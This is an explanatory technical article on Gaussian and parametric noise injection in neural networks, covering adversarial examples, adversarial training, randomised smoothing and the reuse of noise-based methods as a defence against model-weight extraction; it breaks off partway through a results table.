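# Trainable noise as a defence for neural networks: Parametric Noise Injection and protection against model extraction

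## What are noise injection and model extraction, and where do they meet?

Noise injection means adding random numbers to a neural network's inputs, its weights, or the values that pass between its layers. Engineers first used it in training, to keep a network from fitting its examples too closely. Model extraction is an attack in which an outsider recovers or copies a trained network, either by sending it inputs and studying the outputs or by measuring the hardware it runs on. The two subjects have mostly separate literatures. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2021) connected them by adapting an idea from a noise-based defence against a different attack to make a network's weights harder to recover.

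### What a network computes

An image classifier passes pixel values through a sequence of layers to produce a probability for each class. Each layer takes a list of numbers a, multiplies it by a matrix A, adds a vector B and applies a fixed non-linear function g, so its output is g(Aa + B). Training sets the entries of A, called weights, and the entries of B, called biases. Each entry of the output belongs to one neuron, and these output values are called activations. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) uses this notation and deals mainly with networks where g is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron leaves a positive value unchanged and otherwise outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches between those two states, the whole network behaves as a linear function, and attacks on the weights depend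 on this.

In a fully connected layer, every input number feeds every neuron, which is wasteful for images because detecting an edge takes only a small patch. A convolutional layer instead slides a small filter, typically 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 weights, across the image and uses the same weights to compute a weighted sum at each position.

Many networks also contain batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) proposed in *Batch Normalization*. It subtracts the mean of each activation, divides by the standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result with two learned numbers, γ and β: y = γ · (x − mean) / √variance + β, with a tiny constant added to the variance for numerical stability. During training, the mean and variance come from the current small batch of examples, so the output for one example depends on the others in the batch. After training, the network uses fixed statistics,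 so the step becomes a single linear transform. A finished network with batch normalisation therefore gives the same answer to the same input every time, and with ReLU it remains piecewise linear.

The loss, written L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong a network with parameters θ is about an input x whose true label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single correct label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives that label. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each number that might change. Training repeatedly computes the gradient with respect to the weights on a random batch of examples and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Computing the gradient with respect to the input instead shows how to alter a picture so that the network does worse on it. If the alteration is large enough, the picture crosses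 a decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where the two leading classes tie and the predicted label changes.

### Adversarial examples and training against them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that the network misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes can work. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the direction that increases the output raises the output by εmn. For an image, the total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

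The same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which crafts an adversarial example in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

With ε at 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues made a network misclassify 89.4% of altered handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test set. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps of size a. After each step the projection Π brings the input back within the permitted distance of the original:

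x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + a · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)))

Adversarial training turns such attacks to the defender's use. The network trains on adversarial examples generated against its own current weights. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a contest between two optimisers, where δ ranges over the permitted changes and the average runs over the data:

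minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

PGD approximately solves the inner problem, and ordinary training handles the outer one. If the inner maximum were small everywhere, no permitted change could fool the network, but PGD may not find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much worse inputs than PGD, partly because 100,000 random restarts around each of five images all ended at similar losses. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

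Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of ordinary and FGSM losses, which cut its error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they replaced the crafted changes with random ones of the same maximum size, ε. The error was 86.2% when they added or subtracted ε at random in each pixel, and 90.4% when they drew each change uniformly between −ε and ε. Random changes mostly cancel out when the weights sum them, so they seldom push an input towards the decision boundary. The experiment tested only noise added to pixels during training, at a strength the experimenters chose, so it doesn't show what noise inside the layers might do, particularly in combination with adversarial training.

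An attacker's knowledge matters as much as the method. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to query the system. Gray-box attackers fall in between and might, for instance, know the architecture but not the weights. FGSM and PGD both need gradients, which a black-box attacker cannot compute directly. A common workaround is to train a substitute on the target's outputs, which is already a rough form of model extraction, then craft adversarial examples against the substitute and try them on the target.

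### What an extractor is after

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several aims of model extraction, three of which matter here. An attacker may want the model's architecture (the number, kind and size of its layers), its weights, or just a copy that behaves like it, whatever is inside the copy. Achieving one aim can help with another. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) notes that an attacker can often copy a model without knowing its architecture, but that knowing it makes the copy closer.

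An attacker who sees only a network's answers can at best recover a functionally equivalent network, one that agrees with the original on every input. The exact weights cannot be recovered because different weights can produce the same answers. Jagielski and colleagues point out that multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, leaves the network's answers unchanged. Reordering the neurons in a layer also has no effect on the answers. Attacks that compute weights from precisely chosen queries are called cryptanalytic extraction, and Jagielski and colleagues built a practical one for two-layer networks.

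For trained copies, Jagielski and colleagues distinguish fidelity, which is agreement with the original, mistakes included, from accuracy, which is agreement with the truth. An attacker who wants a useful product cares about accuracy, while one planning further attacks wants fidelity. Training tends to fall short of perfect fidelity. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* cites a case in which the attacker had all the training data and settings of the original, yet the copy reached at most 93.4% fidelity because both training runs involved randomness.

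Besides sending queries, an attacker can learn a network's structure from its power consumption, electromagnetic emissions and response times, especially on small devices such as smartcards. Chabanne and colleagues set these side channels aside because, in their view, engineers should address them when implementing the network. They argue that defending against an attacker who only sends queries requires changing the network itself.

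Owners worry about extraction because models are expensive to develop and because a copy helps with further attacks. Jagielski and colleagues gave the example of a model with 340 million parameters that cost $61,000 in hardware per training run, and added that finding the right design often costs more than the final run, even before the cost of data. An attacker who holds a copy has white-box access to it, can compute gradients freely, and can expect many of the resulting adversarial examples to work on the original. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, add that a successful extraction also makes it easier to recover training data.

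Commercial model extraction became a political issue in February 2026. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes disclosures that month of industrial-scale copying, including a report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group of extraction attempts against its Gemini models. On 12 February, OpenAI told a US House committee that Chinese firms were using third-party routers to get around its access restrictions, according to Computer Weekly. Wildeford cautions in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that it is disputed how much capability the copy gains this way. These cases all involve distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Hiding the weights does little to prevent this because the copier doesn't need them.

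### Three things called noise

The word "noise" covers three arrangements in this literature, and an argument that holds for one can fail for another. The first two use fresh noise, which is drawn anew at every forward pass (each run of the network from input to answer), so the same picture can get different answers on two occasions. In the first arrangement, the designer sets the strength of the noise. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) puts an earlier defence in this class, Random Self-Ensemble, which places a layer of noise before each convolution and leaves the level to be chosen by hand. The paper's own method, Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), is the second arrangement. It also draws fresh Gaussian noise, but training sets the strength through a number called the noise coefficient, α. The third arrangement uses frozen noise, a vector that is drawn once and then kept.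 Chabanne and colleagues use it when they train parasitic layers, a small convolutional network inserted into a finished model, to approximate a noisy identity, which is a function that returns its input plus that vector.

| Kind of noise | When the draw happens | What sets the strength | Same input, same answer? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, fixed strength | At every forward pass | The designer | Not always | Random Self-Ensemble |
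| Fresh, trainable strength | At every forward pass | Training, through α | Not always | PNI |
| Frozen | Once, before the parasitic layers train | The designer | Yes | The noisy identity of Chabanne and colleagues |

If a model draws fresh noise for each query, an attacker can send the same query many times and average the answers to reduce the noise. Averaging doesn't help against frozen noise, because the same query always returns the same answer. But frozen noise is part of a fixed function, which cryptanalytic extraction is designed to recover.

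Chabanne and colleagues describe the noise in PNI as "a fixed Gaussian noise", but the published paper, *Parametric Noise Injection* (He, Rakin and Fan, 2019), describes it as "independently sampled" for each inference, as does the team's code page, *CVPR 2019 PNI* (He, Rakin and Fan, 2019). The error may come from the training algorithm, which treats the noise it has just drawn as a constant when it computes gradients. The methods' shared origin does not by itself mean that results obtained with PNI's fresh noise apply to parasitic layers.

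### From one purpose to the other

PNI appeared as a preprint in 2018 and at a computer vision conference in 2019, as a defence against adversarial examples. Over roughly the same period, several groups, including Jagielski's, showed that an outsider could work out the weights of a ReLU network from queries because the network is piecewise linear. Chabanne and colleagues, at the French company Idemia and the engineering school Télécom Paris, wanted to disturb that piecewise linear shape without disturbing the predictions, and cited PNI as the model for their use of noise. PNI adds noise to the network's own values and trains α together with the weights. Chabanne and colleagues instead add noise only to the training targets of their parasitic layers, and train these layers separately from the model they protect, so the owner doesn't have to retrain it. They use adversarial examples to check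 whether the boundaries between classes have moved, which is the case if many of the examples that fooled the original network fail on the protected one. They say that their layers change some adversarial examples but do not prevent them.

### Two senses of "indistinguishable"

"Indistinguishable" can mean two things when it describes a network protected in this way. It can mean that the network's predictions look the same as the original's, so an ordinary user notices no difference. It can also mean that an attacker who probes the network cannot tell the added structure from the real one. The second meaning does not require the additions to be invisible. Chabanne and colleagues worry about parasitic layers that an attacker would never notice, since she could then extract the weights as though the layers were not there. The defence therefore requires her to encounter the added structure and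 be unable to separate it from the original.

Comparing two networks' answers on many inputs gives evidence of whether they make the same predictions. Accuracy alone is a loose guide, because two networks that each get 99% of images right can disagree on as many as 2% of them if they fail on different ones. No finite test can show that they agree on every input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, which means that no efficient general method is known. Parasitic layers alter the function a little by design, so it makes more sense to ask how often the answers differ and on what kinds of input. The kind of input matters because an attacker's queries may look nothing like the test images.

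Showing that the structure is hidden requires trying to extract it, preferably with an attack adapted to look for parasitic layers by someone who knows they are present. Good predictions are not enough, because a neuron that never contributes to the output leaves every answer unchanged and does not hinder an attacker who works from those answers.

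## How does Gaussian noise change the decision boundary a network learns?

Adding fresh Gaussian noise to a network's inputs during training makes its output vary more slowly around the training examples, which tends to move the decision boundary away from them. Adding the same noise only after training leaves the underlying boundary unchanged but makes each answer less reliable. Frozen noise, which is drawn once and reused, shifts the boundary without smoothing it. We can see why in a simple model with a single output and a squared loss.

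### Training noise as a penalty on slope

Suppose the model returns a score f(x), the correct value is y, and the loss is (f(x) − y)². At each training step, the engineer adds to x a fresh vector ξ of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξ·∇f(x) + ½ ξᵀHξ

where ∇f is the gradient of the score with respect to the input and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Now subtract y, square, and average over the noise. Terms with a single factor of ξ cancel, because the noise is positive as often as negative. Each entry of ξ has variance σ², so to second order the average loss is

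(f − y)² + σ²‖∇f‖² + σ²(f − y)∇²f

Here ‖∇f‖ is the length of the gradient, which measures how steep f is at x, and ∇²f is the sum of f's second derivatives, which measures curvature.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that the curvature term drops out at the minimum. A flexible enough model trained with noise ends up within about σ² of the average of y at each x. The errors f − y then nearly cancel when averaged over the targets, even if individual errors are large, so the curvature term shrinks to the order of σ⁴. Bishop's printed equation has an extra factor of ½ on this term, which makes no difference once the term vanishes. The coefficients given here match those in Ghodsi's lecture notes, *Deep Learning*. The remaining term, σ²‖∇f‖², penalises steepness. Bishop pointed out that the penalised loss could be minimised directly, without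 adding noise.

For a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w everywhere and the curvature is zero. The penalty is therefore exactly σ²‖w‖² for noise of any strength, and engineers call this penalty weight decay.

Noise on the weights works differently. If each weight receives fresh noise of standard deviation s, the score of a linear model changes by a random amount with variance s²‖x‖², so the average loss rises by s²‖x‖². This increase depends on the data and not on w, so it doesn't change which weights are best, as Goodfellow (2016) notes for linear regression. In a deeper network it does, because the input x to a later layer is the output of earlier layers, which training can change.

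### From flatter functions to wider margins

The margin of an input is its distance from the decision boundary. To a first approximation, it equals the size of the score divided by the steepness, |f| / ‖∇f‖, so a flatter function has a wider margin provided the score stays the same size. Halving both w and b in a linear classifier halves the steepness but also halves every score, so the boundary doesn't move.

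The rest of the loss prevents training from shrinking everything in this way, because it penalises scores that fall short of their targets. If every training example must keep a score of at least 1 in the right direction, the nearest example lies at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary. The smallest weights that meet this condition therefore give the widest margin.

Bishop found a similar penalty for cross-entropy. In terms of the score z that the network converts into a probability p, the penalty is ½σ² p(1 − p)‖∇z‖². The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 on the boundary and about 0.01 for an example that the network classifies with 99% confidence, so the same gradient is penalized about 25 times as heavily on the boundary as at that example. Training can reduce the penalty by flattening the score around uncertain examples or by moving the boundary away from them.

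### One classifier, with and without a vote

Suppose a linear classifier with w = (3, 4), which has length 5, gives an input a score of 1, and a positive score is correct. The input lies 1/5 = 0.2 from the boundary. Adding fresh Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 to the input makes the score vary with standard deviation 0.2 × 5 = 1. The prediction is correct if the noisy score stays above zero, which happens with probability Φ(1), or about 84%, where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

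A majority vote over several independent draws does better, at about 93% with three draws and 99.6% with eleven. With enough draws, the vote reproduces the noiseless classifier's answer for every input, whether that answer is right or wrong. The table shows results for the same input as an attacker pushes it straight towards the boundary.

| Distance pushed | Score without noise | One noisy prediction is right | Vote over very many draws |
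|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 84% | Right |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 69% | Right |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50% | Tie |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 31% | Wrong |

In the last row, the attack has succeeded, but a single noisy prediction is still right 31% of the time. Test-time noise can therefore raise the measured accuracy on adversarial examples without moving the boundary. It also makes 16% of predictions wrong in the first row, where there was no attack.

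Training with noise, by contrast, could change w itself. It has a lasting effect even if the finished network runs without any noise.

### Randomised smoothing

Voting becomes more useful when the boundary is not a straight line. If a thin sliver of the wrong class runs close to an input, most noisy copies of the input will miss it, and the vote ignores it. Randomised smoothing turns this into a defence with a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g, whose answer at x is the class that f returns most often on x plus Gaussian noise. If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, they prove that no change to x shorter than

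R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer of g. The length here is the ordinary Euclidean one, and R is called the certified radius.

The proof uses the worst-case classifier for the defender. Among all two-class classifiers that return the right class with probability p_A around x, the one whose probability of doing so falls most when the input moves by δ is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to δ. After the move, it returns the right class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The real classifier could be this one, so nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

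In the worked example, R = 0.1 × (1 − (−1)) = 0.2, the true distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves any two-class linear classifier unchanged and certifies its exact margin. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) uses a different formula, R = σ√(−2 ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²)), which would certify a radius of only about 0.16 here.

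For a neural network, the probabilities have to be estimated by sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which is to run the network on many noisy copies of the input, compute a conservative lower bound on p_A, and abstain if the bound is one half or less. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the bound stays slightly below 1, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ.

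A larger σ makes it possible to certify a larger radius but obscures more of the image. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, noise of σ = 0.25 gave 67% ordinary accuracy, and 49% of images were both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3, σ = 1 worked best, with 44% ordinary accuracy and 12% of images both correct and certified. A radius of 1 covers an attack that changes one pixel by its full range of 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

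These results depend on training as well as voting. The underlying network learns from images with the same kind of noise, because a network that fails on noisy copies would produce useless votes. The guarantee covers the outcome of the vote, not a single noisy pass.

### Noise inside the network

PNI adds its noise to weights or activations, so the calculation for inputs needs extending. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, did this for activations, with noise at every layer except the last. For the loss ½(f − y)², the main extra term is

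½ Σₖ σₖ²‖Jₖ‖²

where σₖ is the noise strength at layer k and Jₖ contains the slopes of the network's outputs with respect to that layer's activations. The input counts as layer 0, so Bishop's penalty is the first term of the sum.

This penalty acts most strongly on layers near the output. For instance, the step from layer 3 to layer 4 affects J₀, J₁, J₂ and J₃, while the step from the input to layer 1 affects only J₀. In experiments with two-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, noise at all layers shrank the slope with respect to the input more than noise on the input alone. By the reasoning about margins above, this should leave the boundary further from the data.

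They also showed that the penalty is largest for high-frequency functions, which rise and fall quickly as the input changes. Networks trained with noise to fit a sum of sine waves learned slower-varying curves than networks trained without it. The penalty applies to fast variation whether it comes from overfitting or belongs to the true function, so too much noise reduces accuracy.

The analysis so far describes the average effect of the noise, but each training step uses a single draw. Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*, studied what the averaging leaves out. Additive noise in the activations keeps roughly Gaussian tails as it passes forward through the network, but the noise it produces in the weight gradients is asymmetric and occasionally very large. This can keep training away from the minimum it should reach.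 At a noise variance of 0.1, convolutional networks trained directly on the penalty did better on held-out images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN than networks trained with the noise itself. The 2020 paper had found the two kinds of training almost identical, so the penalty seems a good guide to the direction of the effect but a less certain guide to the trained network's performance.

In *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2022), a linear network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons reached the minimum of the penalised loss whether noise was added to all the weights at once or to one randomly chosen layer at a time. With 300 hidden neurons, the network came close to that minimum only when noise was added to one layer at a time.

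### Noise that the network never trained with

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared noise in training with noise at test time. In one experiment, they added Gaussian noise to the weights of VGG-16, a convolutional network, and tested it on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.01, accuracy on clean images barely fell, but robustness didn't improve. At σ = 0.02, a network that had not trained with noise did no better than random guessing, which gives about 10% accuracy on ten classes. Training with the noise restored the clean accuracy. Training with σ raised to 0.07 made the network more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean images.

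The size of the weights helps explain the collapse at 0.02. The larger filters in VGG-16 have 4,608 weights each, and a common rule for initial weights gives them a standard deviation of √(2/4,608), or about 0.021. Noise of 0.02 is about as large, and every layer adds more. Dziedzic and Krishnan likewise attribute the failure to noise that overwhelms the weights. They got better robustness from noise on activations, which vary about ten times as much as weights and so tolerate stronger noise.

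Noise on the input reduces accuracy less. A different network, ResNet-18, classified 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and uniform noise at test time reduced this to 92.6% at a strength of 0.03 and 70.7% at 0.1. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, input noise and other distortions such as image compression raised accuracy from 0% to about 85%. The size of the distortion mattered much more than its type.

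A flat boundary could not produce that recovery because, as the worked example shows, noise would never correct more than half of the predictions on the wrong side. For noise to correct 85%, most random directions from an adversarial example must lead back to the right class, so these examples must sit in narrow or sharply curved pockets. Dziedzic and Krishnan found some direct evidence for this. On average, the network's output was about ten times more curved around adversarial examples than around the originals. They also found that an attacker can respond by pushing the image deeper into the wrong class, which shrinks the range of noise levels that restore the right answer until it disappears.

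Voting helped against weak attacks, and 16 draws gave most of the benefit. They advise against relying on it when attacks are strong, because voting makes an error more likely when most of the predictions are wrong, as in the last row of the table. How well such defences work against an attacker who averages over the noise is a separate question.

### Noise shaped like the attack

So far the noise has had the same strength in every direction. If its strength instead varies by direction, as described by a covariance matrix C, the penalty σ²‖∇f‖² becomes ∇fᵀC∇f, and training flattens the function mostly along the directions where the noise is large. This suggests making the noise largest along the directions in which attacks perturb the input.

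In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested Gaussian noise as a defence, partly because neurons in the brain's cortex respond differently to repeated views of the same image. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and measured how an attack changed the activations at its second convolutional layer. They then added fresh Gaussian noise at that layer with the same covariance as those changes, froze the weights up to that point, and retrained the later layers on clean images.

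For comparison, they also tested noise that kept each neuron's own variance but dropped the correlations between neurons (diagonal), and noise with the same variance for every neuron (identity). All three kinds of noise had the same average variance. The table gives mean accuracy over ten runs. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that tunes its own step size, and Square is an attack that needs no gradients. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

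| Change to the image | Full covariance | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| Square | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |

(The paper's text gives 55% for full covariance against an almost equally strong AutoPGD attack. It gives the same figure for a much weaker attack, so the 33% is more plausible.)

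The shape of the noise clearly mattered at this layer. At the first convolutional layer, however, full-covariance noise lost its advantage against moderate attacks. With changes of up to 0.10, accuracy against AutoPGD was 56% with diagonal noise and 49% with full-covariance noise. Noise shaped by one gradient attack also worked against others, whereas noise shaped by motion blur or rotation helped little with anything else. In every case, stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean images.

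Ordinary adversarial training still did better under PGD with changes of up to 0.10, scoring 74% against 57% for full-covariance noise. Preble and colleagues call their method a proof of concept. They don't report an attack that averages its gradients over noise draws, so their figures may overstate how well the network would resist one. PNI's noise is also diagonal, meaning it has no correlations, although PNI learns the noise's strength differently.

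### Why frozen noise is different

Suppose a layer outputs a and the designer adds a frozen noise vector v. The next layer computes A(a + v) + B = Aa + (B + Av), so the noise only changes that layer's bias from B to B + Av. The later layers' decision boundaries in the space of a shift by −v but keep their shape and steepness.

In the worked example, adding v = (0.1, −0.05) to every input raises every score by 0.1 and moves the boundary by 0.02. Adding (0.4, −0.3) leaves the scores and the boundary unchanged because 3 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.3 = 0, even though this vector is longer than the distance from the input to the boundary.

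Frozen noise also doesn't smooth a network that trains with it, because the penalty on slope came from the variance between draws, and frozen noise is drawn only once. If the next layer can adjust its bias freely, training can cancel the noise completely by subtracting Av from the bias. A convolutional layer uses the same bias for a given filter at every position in the image, so it may be unable to cancel noise that differs from pixel to pixel. Even then, the noise is only a constant offset at each position.

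If v is added after several non-linear layers, a uniform shift in activation space can correspond to an uneven shift in image space, so some inputs may change class while others equally close to the boundary do not. A perfect noisy identity would move the existing bends in the network's function without adding new ones. The parasitic layers of Chabanne and colleagues only approximate a noisy identity, and any new bends they add must come from their own ReLU neurons.

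## How does Parametric Noise Injection learn how much noise to add?

PNI gives each layer a noise coefficient, α, which sets the strength of the noise. Gradient descent adjusts α together with the weights while the network trains on adversarial examples. α settles at a substantial value in a few layers near the input, but shrinks almost to zero if training leaves out the adversarial examples. The resulting networks withstood the standard attacks of 2018 better than networks with adversarial training alone, though in most cases only while the noise stayed on.

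### Noise levels chosen by hand

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) introduced Random Self-Ensemble, the forerunner of PNI. The network keeps its noise layers on during training and use, and predicts by averaging the class probabilities over several passes. With cross-entropy, the loss of the averaged prediction is never larger than the average loss of the separate predictions, so training on single noisy passes lowers an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction.

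Liu and colleagues tested Random Self-Ensemble with the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network instead of working within a fixed limit. A larger constant c gives more weight to fooling the network and less to keeping the change small. At c = 0.03, a VGG-16 network with Random Self-Ensemble kept 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 48% for the best rival defence and 9% for an undefended network. At c = 0.2, its accuracy fell to 35%. The attack took the defence's randomness into account. Averaging over 50 passes instead of using one raised accuracy by about eight percentage points against weaker attacks but lowered it against the strongest.

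When Liu and colleagues added the noise only at test time, accuracy on clean images fell to about 20%. Dziedzic and Krishnan saw a similar drop in VGG-16. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) also reports that adding Gaussian noise to the weights of an already trained network, at several strengths, did not significantly improve robustness.

Liu and colleagues chose the strength of their noise by hand. They compared four settings, one of them without noise, and kept a standard deviation of 0.2 before the first convolution and 0.1 before all the others. The designer also sets the noise level in PixelDP, the defence in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). PixelDP has a noise layer and borrows from differential privacy, a body of mathematics that limits how much one person's record can change a published statistic. It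 averages a network's scores over many noise draws and bounds how far a small change to the input can move that average, so its guarantee holds whatever attack comes later.

Tuning each layer's noise level separately by trial and error is impractical, because four candidate levels in each of 20 layers give about 1.1 trillion combinations. PNI instead learns the levels by gradient descent.

### One noisy layer, step by step

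Let v be the list of numbers that receives noise. By default it holds the weights of one layer, though it can also hold activations or the input image. At every forward pass, PNI computes the standard deviation σ of the entries of v, draws a fresh Gaussian number ηᵢ with that standard deviation for each entry, multiplies it by α, and adds it:

ṽᵢ = vᵢ + α · ηᵢ,  with ηᵢ ~ N(0, σ²)

The layer then uses ṽ in place of v. The 2018 preprint by He and colleagues gives the standard deviation as √((1/N) Σ(vᵢ − μ)), where μ is the mean of the N entries. This formula omits the square on the bracket, so it would give no noise, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. The intended formula is σ = √((1/N) Σ(vᵢ − μ)²), and the published version states in words that the noise has the same variance as v.

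Suppose a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and α is 0.146, the value He and colleagues report for the first layer of a trained network. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.146 × 0.05 = 0.0073. A weight of 0.08 might act as 0.0876 in one pass and 0.0750 in the next. Training starts from α = 0.25, which would give the noise a standard deviation of 0.0125.

A neuron that takes in a 3 by 3 patch in three colours sums 27 inputs. If each input has size 1, the noise shifts the sum by about 0.0073 × √27 = 0.038. Weights that average zero would typically give a sum of about 0.05 × √27 = 0.26. The ratio of the noise shift to this sum is again 0.146, so α can be read roughly as the layer's noise-to-signal ratio.

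Because PNI ties the noise to σ, doubling the weights also doubles the noise. If the noise had a fixed absolute strength, training could make it negligible by increasing the weights. Noise on weights also differs in pattern from noise on activations, because a convolutional layer applies one filter across the whole image. A single draw of weight noise therefore changes the filter's response everywhere, while activation noise varies from position to position.

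To train α, the algorithm needs the slope of the loss with respect to it. Since ∂ṽᵢ/∂α = ηᵢ, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂α = Σᵢ (∂L/∂ṽᵢ) · ηᵢ

The sum runs over every entry in the layer, and the algorithm treats the drawn noise as a constant. For two weights with loss gradients 0.2 and −0.1 and noise 0.05 and −0.03, the sum is (0.2 × 0.05) + (−0.1 × −0.03) = 0.013. Both draws pushed their weights in a direction that raises the loss, so the update reduces α. If the noise had lowered the loss, the update would have increased α.

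Training updates α by ordinary gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. Parametric Noise Injection applies weight decay to the weights but not to α, because it would pull α towards zero. ResNet-20, the small network used in most of the experiments, has about 270,000 parameters, and one coefficient per layer adds 20 more.

### Why α collapses under ordinary training

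A single noise draw can push α either way, but on average the push is downwards. The expansion that gave a penalty on slope for noisy inputs works for noisy weights too. To second order, the average loss is

L + ½ α²σ² Tr(H)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to v, and Tr(H), the sum of its diagonal entries, measures total curvature. Liu and colleagues derived an expression of the same form for Random Self-Ensemble. In their method σ is fixed, so training can reduce the extra term only by finding flatter weights. PNI offers an easier way to reduce it, which is to turn the noise down.

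The slope of the extra term with respect to α is ασ² Tr(H). Where the curvature is positive, each update removes a fraction of the remaining α, so α decays exponentially. To fall from 0.25 to 0.003, α has to halve a little over six times.

Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning*, studied this decay in a close relative of PNI. They fed one random number into a layer through trainable weights and tracked how those weights changed during training. For a squared loss and linear activations, they showed that the second-order penalty is never negative. In simulations with moderate noise, the noise weights first decayed exponentially, then drifted once the penalty was as small as the random differences between training batches. The same drift would explain why α in PNI ends near zero rather than exactly at zero.

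Noise that fades during training can still make a network more robust. Levi and colleagues switched their noise off for testing, and networks that had started with very strong noise still handled randomly corrupted pictures of clothing better than networks trained without it. But when He and colleagues trained an ordinary PNI ResNet-20 on clean CIFAR-10 images only, no layer kept an α above 0.009, and the network had no protection against crafted attacks. It classified 92.11% of clean images correctly and 0.00% of images altered by PGD.

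### Putting the attack into the training loop

He and colleagues therefore combine PNI with adversarial training. The objective is the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues set out, except that the network, g, is now noisy and its parameters, θ, include the noise coefficients.

In practice they minimise a blend that gives clean and adversarial images equal weight:

L_ens = 0.5 · L(g(x; θ), y) + 0.5 · L(g(x̂; θ), y)

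Here x̂ is the adversarial example that PGD finds. One training step goes as follows.

1. Run the noisy network on a clean batch and note the class it predicts for each image.
2. Craft adversarial examples with seven steps of PGD, changing no pixel by more than 8/255, with the noise switched on throughout.
3. Run the noisy network on the clean and the altered images and average the two losses.
4. Update the weights and every α by gradient descent.

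The attack in step 2 is designed to push the network away from its own prediction rather than from the true label. An attack computed from the true label can leave a trace of that label in the altered image, which the network might learn to recognise. According to He and colleagues' code page, the code by default trains the network for five epochs (passes through the data) before introducing adversarial examples.

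The table shows the results for ResNet-20 with noise on the weights, under three ways of training. The five layers listed are the network's first five.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, no noise in the attack step | Adversarial training, noise in the attack step |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, layer 1 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.146 |
| α, layer 2 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.081 |
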